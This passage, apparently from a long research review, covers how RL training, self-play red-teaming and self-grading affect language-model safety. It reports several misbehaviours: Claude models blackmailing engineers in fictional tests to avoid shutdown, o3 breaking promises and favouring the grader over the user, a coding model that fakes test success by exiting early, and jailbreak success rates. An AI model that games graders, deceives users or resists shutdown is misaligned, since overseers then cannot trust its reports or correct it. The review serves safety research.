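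Imitating a correct solution can therefore reduce safety a little or a lot, depending on what comes before the solution. Much of the harm in OpenThinker and s1.1 may have come from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rather than from supervised fine-tuning itself. The researchers also compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on the same model and questions, for the same number of updates, but they reported only the two versions' performance, not their safety.

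The imitation experiment by Shao and colleagues comes closest to filling this gap, because their coding model imitated its own solutions rather than another model's reasoning. Imitation still lowered its safety by 18 points, compared with 7 for reinforcement learning, which supports the ranking in Cho and colleagues' results. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works with answers the model already tends to give, so the model needs to change less. But reinforcement learning still lowered safety, even with checkable rewards.

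### Changes that refusal tests miss

A model might keep refusing harmful requests while it gets worse in other ways. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "RLVR tax" for side effects such as answering when it would be better to admit ignorance, overconfidence, and following instructions less closely. Tu and colleagues also argue that longer reasoning gives attackers more to exploit and can leak private information, and they cite high attack success rates for reasoning models.

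The first of these drawbacks follows from Cho and colleagues' formula. A simple answer checker gives no reward for "I don't know" but rewards a guess that happens to be right. Suppose a model says "I don't know" 90% of the time, guesses the other 10%, and one guess in ten is right. With β at 0.1, guessing gets a weight of e^(0.1/0.1), or 2.72, so the share of honest admissions falls to 77%, as refusals did in the earlier example. So the reward and the desirable behaviour are not independent, even though a program can check every answer.

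On a set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model, left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, left only 81. But R1 was more accurate on the questions both models attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), and its confidence was closer to its real accuracy. The same test gives little reason to blame RLVR in particular. Qwen2.5 32B Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, an RL-trained reasoning model of the same size left 63, and a model trained on R1's answers by supervised fine-tuning left 76. Accuracy on the shared questions was about 17% for all three. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the tax is neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR.

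Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, tested a wider range of behaviour and found that models trained with reinforcement learning gave less toxic replies than supervised reasoning models but stereotyped more often. With neutral instructions, the average toxicity of replies was 17.7% for ordinary instruction-tuned models, 31.4% for models trained with reinforcement learning and 41.9% for supervised reasoning models. The stereotyping rates for the same three groups were 4.9%, 14.4% and 4.5%.

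However, the three models in the reinforcement-learning group had at most 4 billion parameters, while the ordinary models had up to 14 billion, so size may explain some of the difference. Kini and colleagues tested refusals of harmful requests only in models that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so they did not test Cho and colleagues' main claim.

We would expect training to change behaviour on unrelated prompts, because a model uses the same weights for all prompts, and the researchers measured whether it does. DeepScaleR, a small model trained on maths with reinforcement learning, had a KL divergence from Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct of about 19 on ordinary ethical questions and 346 on prompts that invite toxic text. These are large shifts on prompts unrelated to maths. But DeepScaleR's developers started from a small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and that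 model's divergences were already 27 and 357, so most of the shift probably happened before the reinforcement learning began.

### Evidence from OLMo 3

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. They tested twelve versions of OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Five of the versions were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, each on a different kind of task. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each final answer was unsafe.

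| Version of OLMo 3 7B | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% |
| RL on maths | 35.1% |
| RL on code | 25.7% |
| RL on following instructions | 10.3% |
| RL on a mixture of tasks | 20.2% |
| RL on general tasks | 55.7% |

Maths training made little difference. Unsafe answers fell by 4 points on SORRY-Bench and rose by 4 on AILuminate, a set of 1,200 hazardous prompts. These small changes fit Cho and colleagues' view quite well. Code training was followed by fewer unsafe answers, whereas all the Absolute Zero models, which also trained on code, became less safe. The spread from 10.3% to 55.7% suggests that safety depends heavily on the choice of task, and that "reinforcement learning" is too broad a category to predict it.

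These versions had no refusal training that could be undone, though, and a change of format complicates the comparison. The base model received each request as raw text to continue, while later versions received it as a chat message. The chat format alone may make a model respond more safely.

The finished versions of OLMo 3 are more informative, because they had learned to refuse before reinforcement learning started. In the Instruct version, 3.0% of answers on SORRY-Bench were unsafe after supervised fine-tuning. The rate rose during the next stage, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning then brought it down to 3.9%. The Think version, which reasons at length before answering, followed the same pattern and went from 8.9% to 7.6% overall. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't weaken refusals on this benchmark in either version. But on AILuminate,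 the Instruct version's rate of unsafe answers rose from 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 9.8% at the end of training, though the middle stage caused at least part of that rise.

Longer reasoning can also change a model's safety without any training. Latif and colleagues compared Qwen3 models answering with and without a written reasoning stage, using the same weights. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe final answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. In the 8-billion-parameter model it rose only from 18.3% to 20.0%, which could be due to chance. If RLVR teaches a model to reason for longer, some of the change in its safety score may come from the extra reasoning, even if the model is as likely as before to refuse when it answers without reasoning.

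## The view that models can train themselves to be safer

Most of the loops described so far reward something other than safety. But a model that can write and mark its own programming exercises might also be able to write and mark exercises in good behaviour. Several research groups have tried this, and their models became considerably safer. In every case, though, the model had outside help, such as a written list of principles or a second model that graded its answers. How far a model can improve its own safety therefore depends on what that help contributes, and on whether training can correct a mistake that the model also makes when it judges its own answers.

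### Constitutional AI

The idea dates from December 2022, when *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) described an assistant trained at Anthropic without human labels showing which answers were harmful. The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful, gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and asked it to criticise and rewrite each answer. When a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. It then wrote that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and gave a new answer advising the user against it. The model revised its answer to each prompt four times, each time following a principle picked at random from a set of 16. The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

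The second stage used reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model chose the less harmful one according to one of the principles. The researchers used 182,831 of these choices and 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness to train a preference model, which scores answers. They then used its scores as the reward.

Crowdworkers then compared the result with models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, the constitutional models were less harmful. This advantage came from the second stage, because after the first stage alone the model was still more harmful than the one trained on human labels. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasive refusal if both were harmless, while the older human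 labels had probably rewarded evasion.

Training for too long made the models overly harsh or led them to add stock reassurances to most answers, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". This fits Millidge's warning about training hard against a weaker judge. The judge also became overconfident when it reasoned step by step, which led the trained models to give more extreme answers unless the researchers kept its probabilities between 40% and 60%.

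People still supplied a great deal. They wrote the principles and 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and they made all the judgements of helpfulness.

### SIGMA

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, removed most of these human contributions. They gave Qwen3.6 27B a *model specification*, a document that describes how a model should behave and why. The specification had eight sections on safety, ethics and helpfulness, adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and from the principles that Li and colleagues used. They also supplied a short list of subject areas and types of failure. The model did the rest in three steps.

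First, it wrote brief contrasts between good and bad behaviour and developed them into scenarios, keeping 935 after filtering out unsuitable or repetitive ones.

Next, the model turned the scenarios into dilemmas, each a pair of prompts that differed in one decisive fact. For example, an assistant might have a manager's approval to delete some files in one prompt but not in the other. The model also wrote a rubric for marking answers to each prompt, and examples of good and bad answers. It then checked that the good answer passed the rubric, the bad answer failed, and the rubric agreed with the specification. The model also attempted both prompts, and if it passed easily, it had to make the task harder. This produced 7,137 pairs.

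Finally, the model trained on the prompts and marked its own answers with the reward

$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i(x,y) \times \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(x,y)$$

Here each c is 1 if the answer meets a rubric point and 0 if it doesn't, and each s is 1 or 0 in the same way for a section of the specification. M is the number of rubric points and K is the number of sections. An answer that meets three of four rubric points scores 0.75 if it meets all eight sections and 0.375 if it meets only four.

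The researchers tried both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt with the specification in its context, then learned to imitate the best answer without the specification. This is close to self-distillation with a fixed teacher, where the specification serves as the hint. In RL, the model learned directly from the reward and graded only its final answers, not its reasoning.

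The first four rows of the table below cover safety, and the last three cover general ability. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100.

| Test | Original | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm: carrying out harmful tasks (lower is safer) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Agentic Misalignment: blackmail, leaks or letting someone die (lower is safer) | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| InstrumentalEval: seeking power or evading shutdown (lower is safer) | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |
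| SycophancyEval: giving the right answer after a user objects | 84.2 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| GPQA Diamond: hard science questions | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.2 |
| MMLU-Pro: general knowledge | 86.8 | 84.7 | 87.0 |
| IFEval: following precise instructions | 91.5 | 92.1 | 88.4 |

Although the model trained only on single exchanges, its safer behaviour carried over to the first two tests, where it controlled software tools over many steps. It still completed the harmless versions of the AgentHarm tasks as well as before, and it refused harmless requests only slightly more often. The small losses in general ability seem acceptable given the improvement in safety, but the method didn't make the model more capable.

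Simpler prompts can produce most of the improvement that the elaborate dilemmas do. For comparison, the researchers used a version of Deliberative Alignment, which trains a model to reason about the specification, with simpler prompts that the model also wrote. With supervised fine-tuning, this method reduced the Agentic Misalignment rate from 79.1% to 11.6%, while SIGMA reduced it to 3.8%. Training on about 1,900 carefully chosen examples, with help from stronger models, reduced it only to 27.2%.

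The self-checking helped. When the researchers trained on the first drafts of the tasks, the model misbehaved in 20.3% of cases after reinforcement learning, instead of 9.0%. The improvement depended heavily on the model thinking before it acted. With its written reasoning switched off, the fine-tuned model misbehaved in 38.4% of cases, up from 3.8%.

### One model as attacker and defender

SIGMA's dilemmas stay the same during training, so the model could learn to handle them and remain vulnerable to new tricks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* introduces Self-RedTeam, a method that produces new attacks as the model improves. The same model acts as attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to get past the defender, or harmless ones to look suspicious. The defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning.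 A separate model, WildGuard, then checks whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.

The defender gains points for a harmless answer and for refusing only when it should. If each is worth one point, refusing a harmful request earns 2 points and complying with it loses 2. Helping with a harmless request also earns 2 points, but refusing it earns 0, because the point gained for a harmless answer cancels the point lost for a wrong refusal. The attacker gets the opposite score. It also loses points if it changes a harmless request into a harmful one or the reverse, which keeps it from sending only harmful requests.

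The researchers support the method with a theorem. In simplified form, the attacker tries to lower the defender's average reward, V, and the defender tries to raise it:

$$V = \sum_{y_A} \pi_A(y_A) \sum_{y_D} \pi_D(y_D \mid y_A)\, r(y_A, y_D)$$

Here y with subscripts A and D stands for what the attacker and defender write, and π for their strategies, which set the probability of each text. The reward r is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. According to the theorem, the defender answers every prompt safely at any such equilibrium.

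To prove this, suppose the defender answers even one prompt unsafely. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score to −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would have a reason to change its strategy, and the pair can't be an equilibrium.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, and it assumes an attacker that can find any prompt that works. "Safe" means only that the judge considers the answer safe. The proof also relies on a defender that refuses everything, so it fails if the rules forbid refusing harmless requests, although the researchers argue that the theorem still holds in that case. To repair the proof, they would have to assume that some permitted defender already handles every request safely, which is roughly what the training is supposed to produce.

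The experiments are more persuasive. The researchers trained five models, starting from 26,000 requests written in advance, half of them harmful. For Qwen2.5 14B, the attack success rate on disguised harmful requests from a collection called WildJailbreak fell from 74.2% to 37.2%. Training only the defender, on fixed attacks, lowered it to 50.5%. The two methods did about equally well on some other tests, including plain requests from HarmBench.

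Self-play also worked on a Llama 3.1 8B model whose refusals had been deliberately removed. Its attack success rate on plain HarmBench requests fell from 74.7% to 4.8%. This shows that the method can create refusals as well as strengthen existing ones, though the model also refused noticeably more harmless requests after training.

X-Teaming, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, still succeeded on 66% of tested behaviours with the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 76%. The defender was trained on single requests and had evidently not learned to recognise a harmful request that develops over a conversation.

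### When both players share the same weights

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), a paper led from King's College London, objects that a model playing both sides can settle into agreement with itself.

The first criticism is that the theorem doesn't favour an ideal defender, which refuses only when necessary, over one that refuses everything. Both can be part of an equilibrium, the latter if the attacker sends only prompts that can't earn a helpful answer any points. This is a fair criticism of the guarantee, but less so of the training. Self-RedTeam makes the attacker use harmless requests half the time, so a defender that always refuses scores worse than one that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The trained Qwen2.5 14B model still answered about 97% of WildJailbreak's suspicious-looking but harmless requests.

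The second argument is about learning. Leaving aside the points for format and for keeping a request's intent, the combined update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_D \mid y_A) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_A)\big)\big]$$

When the defender resists an attack, r is positive, so the first term makes the defender's answer more likely and the second makes the failed attack less likely. When an attack succeeds, both effects reverse. Any attacker should drop attacks that fail, but because both terms change the same weights, learning to resist a trick might also make the model worse at using it. The defender would then gradually face weaker attacks.

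La Malfa and colleagues therefore froze the original model and gave the attacker and the defender separate small sets of extra weights, called adapters. Against the original models, the resulting attackers succeeded with 35% of 100 harmful requests at 3 billion parameters and 24% at 7 billion, compared with 18% and 9% for attackers that shared their weights with the defender. A follow-up, *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), measured the updates directly and found that the two roles pushed shared weights in opposing directions. Separate adapters removed this conflict, as expected, because the two roles no longer updated the same weights.

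But stronger attackers didn't always produce safer defenders. The table gives the attack success rates that La Malfa and colleagues measured on disguised harmful requests.

| Qwen2.5 model | Test | Original | Shared weights | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | WildJailbreak | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 3B | HarmBench | 24.1% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| 7B | WildJailbreak | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
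| 7B | HarmBench | 23.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 14B | WildJailbreak | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| 14B | HarmBench | 11.9% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

Separate adapters were much better for the smallest model but worse on most tests for the largest. Perhaps a larger model has enough capacity to learn both roles without much interference. The adapters also contain only about 2% as many weights as the model, which may limit what the defender can learn. Sharing weights seems to weaken the attacker without stopping the defender from improving. The size of the improvement is less certain, because La Malfa and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak than the original researchers reported.

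Other groups avoid the problem by using different models for the two roles. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains a separate attacker and defender whose rewards need not be exact opposites, and OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker against a varied group of defenders. These methods should keep challenging the defenders, but they are further from a model improving itself.

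### Which alignment training carries over

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting this, mostly using training data that Claude models had written.

They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that resembled the tests, in which the assistant had an opportunity to do something unethical and didn't take it. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. The assistant behaved equally well in both sets of examples, so the difference came mostly from the reasons it gave.

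Training on a dataset even less similar to the original tests achieved the same 1% rate with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In the dataset's conversations, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Claude wrote each answer, reviewed it against the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote it. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. The model trained on the rewritten answers also did better on a broader automated test of alignment than the models trained on scenarios resembling the original tests.

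The broader test matters because a developer can easily improve a score without improving much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in unfamiliar situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. Pretraining text includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the prompt gave the AI a different name. They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

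For self-training, it also matters whether such improvements survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues report that they did, and that alignment kept improving during the reinforcement learning that followed. But alignment also improved in the comparison model, which hadn't had the extra alignment training, so the reinforcement learning was helping alignment, or at least not harming it. The result therefore doesn't show whether the gains would survive training that makes a model less safe. OpenAI's experiment with similar stories was less encouraging, because most of the difference between its two models had disappeared after training on maths and code. In a later project, Anthropic had AI agents develop alignment training themselves but did not test whether the gains lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

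### What comes from outside the loop

All of these methods depend on something that the model being trained didn't produce. The table lists the main contributions.

| Method | What people wrote or chose | What judges safety |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Principles, many of the harmful prompts, labels for helpfulness | A language model applying the principles |
| SIGMA | A specification, subject areas and types of failure | The model itself |
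| Self-RedTeam | Rules for the rewards, a collection of starting requests | WildGuard |
| *Teaching Claude Why* (advice data) | A constitution and instructions for writing the data | Claude, reviewing its answers against the constitution |

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) made a model safer by training it on its own answers, with a small outside contribution. The method started with prompts already sorted into harmful and harmless. For each harmful prompt, the model was told that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. The model wrote its own reasoning and refusal, Llama Guard 3 discarded any unsafe answers, and the model then trained on the rest without the instruction. For Qwen3 1.7B, the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 52.7% to 28.7%, while its average on reasoning tests barely changed, from 64.9% to 64.4%. The model evidently already knew how to refuse,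 but it never had to work out which requests were harmful, because the labels and the guard model did that.

Many other methods that their designers call self-improvement also rely on a separate judge. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) has one model attack and defend, but another model scores the answers from 1 to 5. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) ran up to 15 rounds of attacks and retraining on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. One outside model scored safety and another scored helpfulness.

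An outside judge also makes mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them. The Self-RedTeam paper checked for this by replacing WildGuard with a newer judge, Qwen3Guard, during training. Safety improved slightly on most tests, including those that WildGuard scored. The model also became more resistant to attacks that other judges scored, so it can't have learned only to exploit WildGuard's mistakes.

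Even an accurate judge helps a model improve only at what the judge checks. In *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair*, one model learns both to create bugs and to fix them, and software tests check the repairs. The tests were reliable, but they didn't check whether the bugs were realistic. The model got better at fixing its own bugs and worse at fixing real ones. A model that writes its own ethical dilemmas could similarly become good at those dilemmas without preparing for the ones it will meet in use.

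SIGMA comes closest to having no outside judge, so it is the best case for examining whether a model can correct a mistake it doesn't recognise. Suppose a model judges it acceptable to read a colleague's private messages to finish a job faster. It might write a rubric that allows this, approve the rubric and then give full marks to an answer that does it. Training would then reinforce the mistake. Having the model check its own work would not help much. Two independent judges that each miss 10% of bad answers would both miss only about 1%, but a model that judges twice with the same blind spot could still miss the full 10%.

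Two of the researchers' findings suggest that this limitation is real. In a small trial, they showed the model the specification, had it answer a sample of simple prompts, and asked it to judge whether its answers followed the specification. It approved every answer. They may all have been good, but the model can't learn from judgements that are all the same. The researchers also trained the model on their harder tasks using only its judgement of whether it had followed the specification, without the rubrics. Its AgentHarm score rose from 22.6 to 26.7, meaning it became slightly more likely to do harm. The more specific questions in the rubrics seem to have made its judgement more useful.

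Kutasov and colleagues tried choosing training examples with the preference model that Anthropic normally used to score Claude's answers, but this worked even less well than the simple filter that had reduced misbehaviour to 15%. They suspect that the preference model shared Claude's poor idea of how to behave in those situations. Having Claude reread part of its constitution and rewrite the answer did work.

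So a model can correct some mistakes in its usual judgement, provided someone has written down a better standard and the model understands it. Because the written standard brings in information from people, the argument by Wang and colleagues that isolated systems lose safety doesn't rule out these methods. But if the standard leaves something out, or the model misreads it, the loop has no obvious way to detect the error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce flawed values in a specification. When they used only the section on helpfulness to generate the training answers, the model became no better at avoiding harmful tasks or power-seeking.

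These studies also used only one round of training, so we don't know whether a model that judges itself would keep improving or gradually amplify its mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving a model a known blind spot, leaving any mention of the blind spot out of the specification, and measuring it over about ten rounds. If the blind spot shrank, the model would be correcting an error that nobody had pointed out, which none of these studies has shown.

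## The view that the main risk is what the reward teaches

Refusal tests can miss a kind of damage that some researchers consider more serious than lost refusals. A model trained for reward may learn something about reward itself, for instance that the grader's verdict matters more than the user's request. On this view, losing refusals is less serious because a developer can detect the loss with a benchmark like HarmBench and retrain the model. A model that has learned to seek high scores could refuse every harmful request on that benchmark because it predicts that refusals will score well, then behave differently when it predicts that its answers won't be graded.

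*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Reward-seeking* is a learned tendency to work out what the grader rewards and supply it, even against the wishes of users or developers. People often confuse the two, and Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses examples to distinguish them. A well-known game-playing AI steered its boat in circles because this earned points. This was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because the AI had no concept of a grader. A coding model might consider writing the expected test results straight into its program, then decide against it because a grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward without hacking, and nobody could find the problem by inspecting its code, because the code is what the user wanted.

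### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Coding tasks with checkable rewards are prone to reward hacking because the reward usually depends only on whether the tests pass. In an example from *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a user asks for a function that checks whether one list contains another, and supplies the tests. The model writes a function that shuts down the whole program and reports success. The program ends before any test can fail, so a checker that relies on the success report gives full marks.

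Reward hacking on coding tasks produces only bad code unless the model learns something broader from it. Each update strengthens whatever in the model produced the rewarded answer, which might be a narrow Python trick or a general readiness to ignore what people want when doing so earns reward. In *emergent misalignment*, the second kind of result, training on one narrow form of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which training on overt reward hacking had this effect. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) lists deception, sabotage of research and help with harmful activities among the behaviours that might follow.

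One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that hacking is allowed, which is meant to change what the model learns from hacking but not to stop it. In one prompt, *Shallow Beliefs* lists known hacks, asks the model to use them whenever it can, and adds, "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case." A model that hacks after reading this is following instructions, so the training update is less likely to strengthen a disregard for them.

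Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial fix that can still leave a model generalising badly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when the prompt contains certain cues. A developer who tested the model without those cues would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone. Teaching the model through invented documents doesn't look like an adequate substitute, since *Shallow Beliefs* found that this did not protect against emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

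### When the grader and the user disagree

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeker and a well-aligned model act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, researchers have to create a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the user wants. They could state the conflict in the prompt, but capable models may recognise it as a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and submitted the code the user would prefer. This might be good alignment or reward-seeking aimed at a different grader.

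The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed by training them on invented documents such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. They made two copies of each model. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded one coding style and that users preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed this. They trained each copy on about 9,200 documents, half for each side. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. Other versions replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

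The documents had to describe both sides. In early trials that covered only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership wanted it too. Similarly, a model may follow a grader's taste because it infers that users share it. Documents that describe the grader and users as having conflicting preferences rule out that explanation.

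The measure compares the two copies:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here p is how often the model uses a style after reading that the grader favours it and the other party doesn't, and q is how often it uses the same style after reading the reverse. Each term is the logarithm of the odds. A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known party, and on short Python tasks it identified the right party each time.

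They then applied it to saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a single capability-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and EU law, the results changed comparatively little, so the run didn't just make the model more responsive to all kinds of documents.

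A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had made an explicit promise and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other's implied the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
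|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Later in the run | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the earlier version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the later one.

The later version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents, so the 87% doesn't mean the documents made it more dishonest. The 9% is more striking, because believing that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped the behaviour. That is good news only if the model keeps believing it. A developer who saw such a model keep its promises in a test would learn little about what it would do with no grader present.

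These versions of o3 had also had no safety training, so the figures don't show how OpenAI's released model would behave. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and they can't rule out that some difference between the sets of documents favoured the grader. The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on OLMo 3 from before and after training with checkable rewards and did not find the effect. OLMo 3 may have had too little of this training or too little awareness of graders, but nobody has tested either explanation.

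The method also connects reward hacking to reward-seeking. On gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points on average. On a version that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards, the shift was 86 points. That training seems to have made the model's behaviour depend much more on its beliefs about the grader, even in tasks where cheating wasn't the issue.

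Some models already show the tendency without invented documents. In one transcript, the user asked for an odd number, but data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. A late version of o3 deliberately gave an even number. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking. On their targeted evaluations, though, two versions of o3 wrote out reasoning about graders in 30% to 32% of cases and took an action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

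### How a trait spreads when the reward ignores it

None of the o3 rewards asked for grader-pleasing as such, so we need some account of how training strengthens a trait that the reward never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found that a formula from evolutionary biology applies. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how the average level of a trait changes under natural selection:

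$$\Delta T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t) + \mathbb{E}[\omega_t \, \Delta s_t]$$

T is the average level of the trait at step t, s is the amount of the trait in a particular answer, and ω is the factor by which the update multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance is positive when answers with more of the trait gain probability. The last term accounts for changes in s for the same answer. It is zero for any trait that people can judge from the text alone, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

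Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and an update multiplies the probability of each of those by 1.2 and of each of the others by 0.8. The covariance between agreement and the multiplier is 0.1, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 60%. This could happen even if the reward depended only on correctness, for example if the users happened to be right more often than not.

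Cho and colleagues used the same kind of covariance to argue that training on checkable tasks doesn't affect safety, but they calculated the change in probabilities from the reward, one prompt at a time. Soubki and colleagues measure the change by comparing the model's probabilities on prompts outside the training set before and after an update. This captures the side effects of shared weights, which the earlier theorem left out. Their method requires the updated model, so it can explain a change only after the update.

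An experiment tested the formula with Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint such as "Another person suggested D." Only the correct answer earned reward, whatever the hint. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The formula closely matched how this tendency grew.

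The researchers call the behaviour sycophancy, which may be too strong. For a model that is bad at arithmetic, copying a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so the model learned a sensible shortcut that failed when the hints changed. But the experiment does show that a model can learn to rely on unreliable hints even when the checker marks every answer correctly, because the checker doesn't assess how the model reached its answers.

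A forecast of how training will change a model has to use information available before the training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts changes during reinforcement learning from how common a behaviour is at the start and how much more reward it gets than the alternatives. This was more accurate than using the starting frequency alone. Starting frequency still matters because a behaviour that never appears can't be rewarded. Before a long training run, a developer could use the same approach to look for bad behaviours that are rare but highly rewarded.

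Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a similar purpose. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups.

Variety in training may create one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, which analyses an earlier toy model, hypothesises that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model has a habit that works in one environment and a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards, which it uses 10,000 times less often. Each update multiplies the weight of whatever works in the current environment by 1.1. After 100 updates in one environment, both have grown by a factor of about 13,800, so the habit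 is still 10,000 times as common. If the 100 updates are instead spread over 100 environments, each with its own habit, each habit grows by a factor of only 1.1, while the general strategy still grows by a factor of about 13,800 and overtakes each of them.

In *Physics of RL* too, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however rare it is at the start. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the point informally. It suggests that training may favour widely applicable patterns of thought because it reinforces them in more situations.

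Reward-seeking isn't the only general strategy, which weakens this argument. Trying to do what the user wants also works in most environments, so training on varied environments should favour it too. The two strategies earn the same reward unless the grader fails to reward the intended behaviour, and only then does reward-seeking have an advantage. Variety therefore seems most dangerous when many of the environments have exploitable graders. With better rewards it may be useful, as in OpenAI's work on beneficial traits.

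### When the model supplies the reward

In all of these experiments, the reward came from outside the model. The o3 run and the arithmetic test are evidence about training on checkable rewards, which Absolute Zero also uses, but not about training in which a model grades its own outputs. Self-grading adds a different problem, because the model's errors also affect the reward.

The clearest case is the majority-vote reward. In the earlier example, a model answered a question eight times and gave 45 (wrong) four times, 63 (correct) three times and 84 once. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, study what happens next. In its simplest form, the update to each answer's score is

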